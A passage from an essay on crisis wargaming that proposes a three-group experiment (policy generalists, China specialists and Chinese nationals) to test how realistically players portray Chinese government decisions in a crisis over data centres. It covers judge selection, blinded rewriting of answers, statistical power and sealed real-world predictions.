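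If all three teams close the data centres, the US players can rely on that answer more than on any single specialist's opinion. If only the suspicious team delays, Washington first has to show that the request is not a trick. Armstrong advises running about five sessions with each brief, which would mean about 15 sessions for the three briefs. With two players on each side for an hour, 15 sessions would take 60 player hours, or five hours with a dozen people.

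### A test with three groups of players

Nobody seems to have measured how much any of these remedies improves a portrayal of China. An organiser could find out by running the same crisis with ten teams of three from each of three groups: Western policy people with no China background, Western China specialists, and Chinese nationals. Every team would get the same brief and the same messages from Washington, in the same order. Washington would first ask for the data centres to close, then put forces in the Pacific on alert, and finally offer technical data.

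After each message the team writes down what it does, which Chinese body gives the order, how long this takes and what it tells Washington. The Chinese nationals can play in Chinese. An editor then rewrites all the answers in the same plain English form, so that idioms and abbreviations do not reveal who wrote them. The judges rate each move from 0 to 10 by how likely the Chinese government would be to make it, and guess which group it came from. If they guess correctly much more than a third of the time, the editing has failed to hide which group wrote the answers.

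They should also mark whether a move is too friendly or too hostile, and whether it makes China look too united or too divided. Otherwise opposite errors could cancel out. If half of the generalist teams rush to help Washington and the other half threaten war, their average might look like a sensible Chinese policy even though no team chose it.

The choice of judges matters as much as the choice of players. American China specialists would probably prefer moves by other American China specialists, because they have read the same books. The panel should therefore also include Chinese scholars, as well as diplomats from a third country such as Singapore, and the organiser should report each group's ratings separately. She could also test the judges by including some real decisions by the Chinese government, with the details disguised, since judges who rate those as unlikely are unreliable on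 the other moves.

With thirty teams, the organiser could detect only a large difference. If the ratings of teams in the same group typically differ from the group's average by about two points, ten teams per group give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of just over 2.5 points. Twenty teams per group would reduce the detectable gap to about 1.8 points, but the organiser would need 60 Chinese nationals willing to play their own government. She could recruit Chinese graduate students abroad more easily than scholars in Beijing, though the students may know less about how officials think and have just as much reason to be careful.

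High ratings would still show only that informed people find a move plausible. McGeorge Bundy thought the outcome of the second Sigma game too harsh, and as a judge he might well have marked down the team that played Hanoi accurately. So the organiser should also ask all three groups to make sealed predictions about real events, such as whether Beijing will name the agency at its end of the incident channel by a certain date, or what it will ask for at the next round of AI talks. These questions are easier than what Xi would do in an emergency, but the organiser will be able to check the answers within months.
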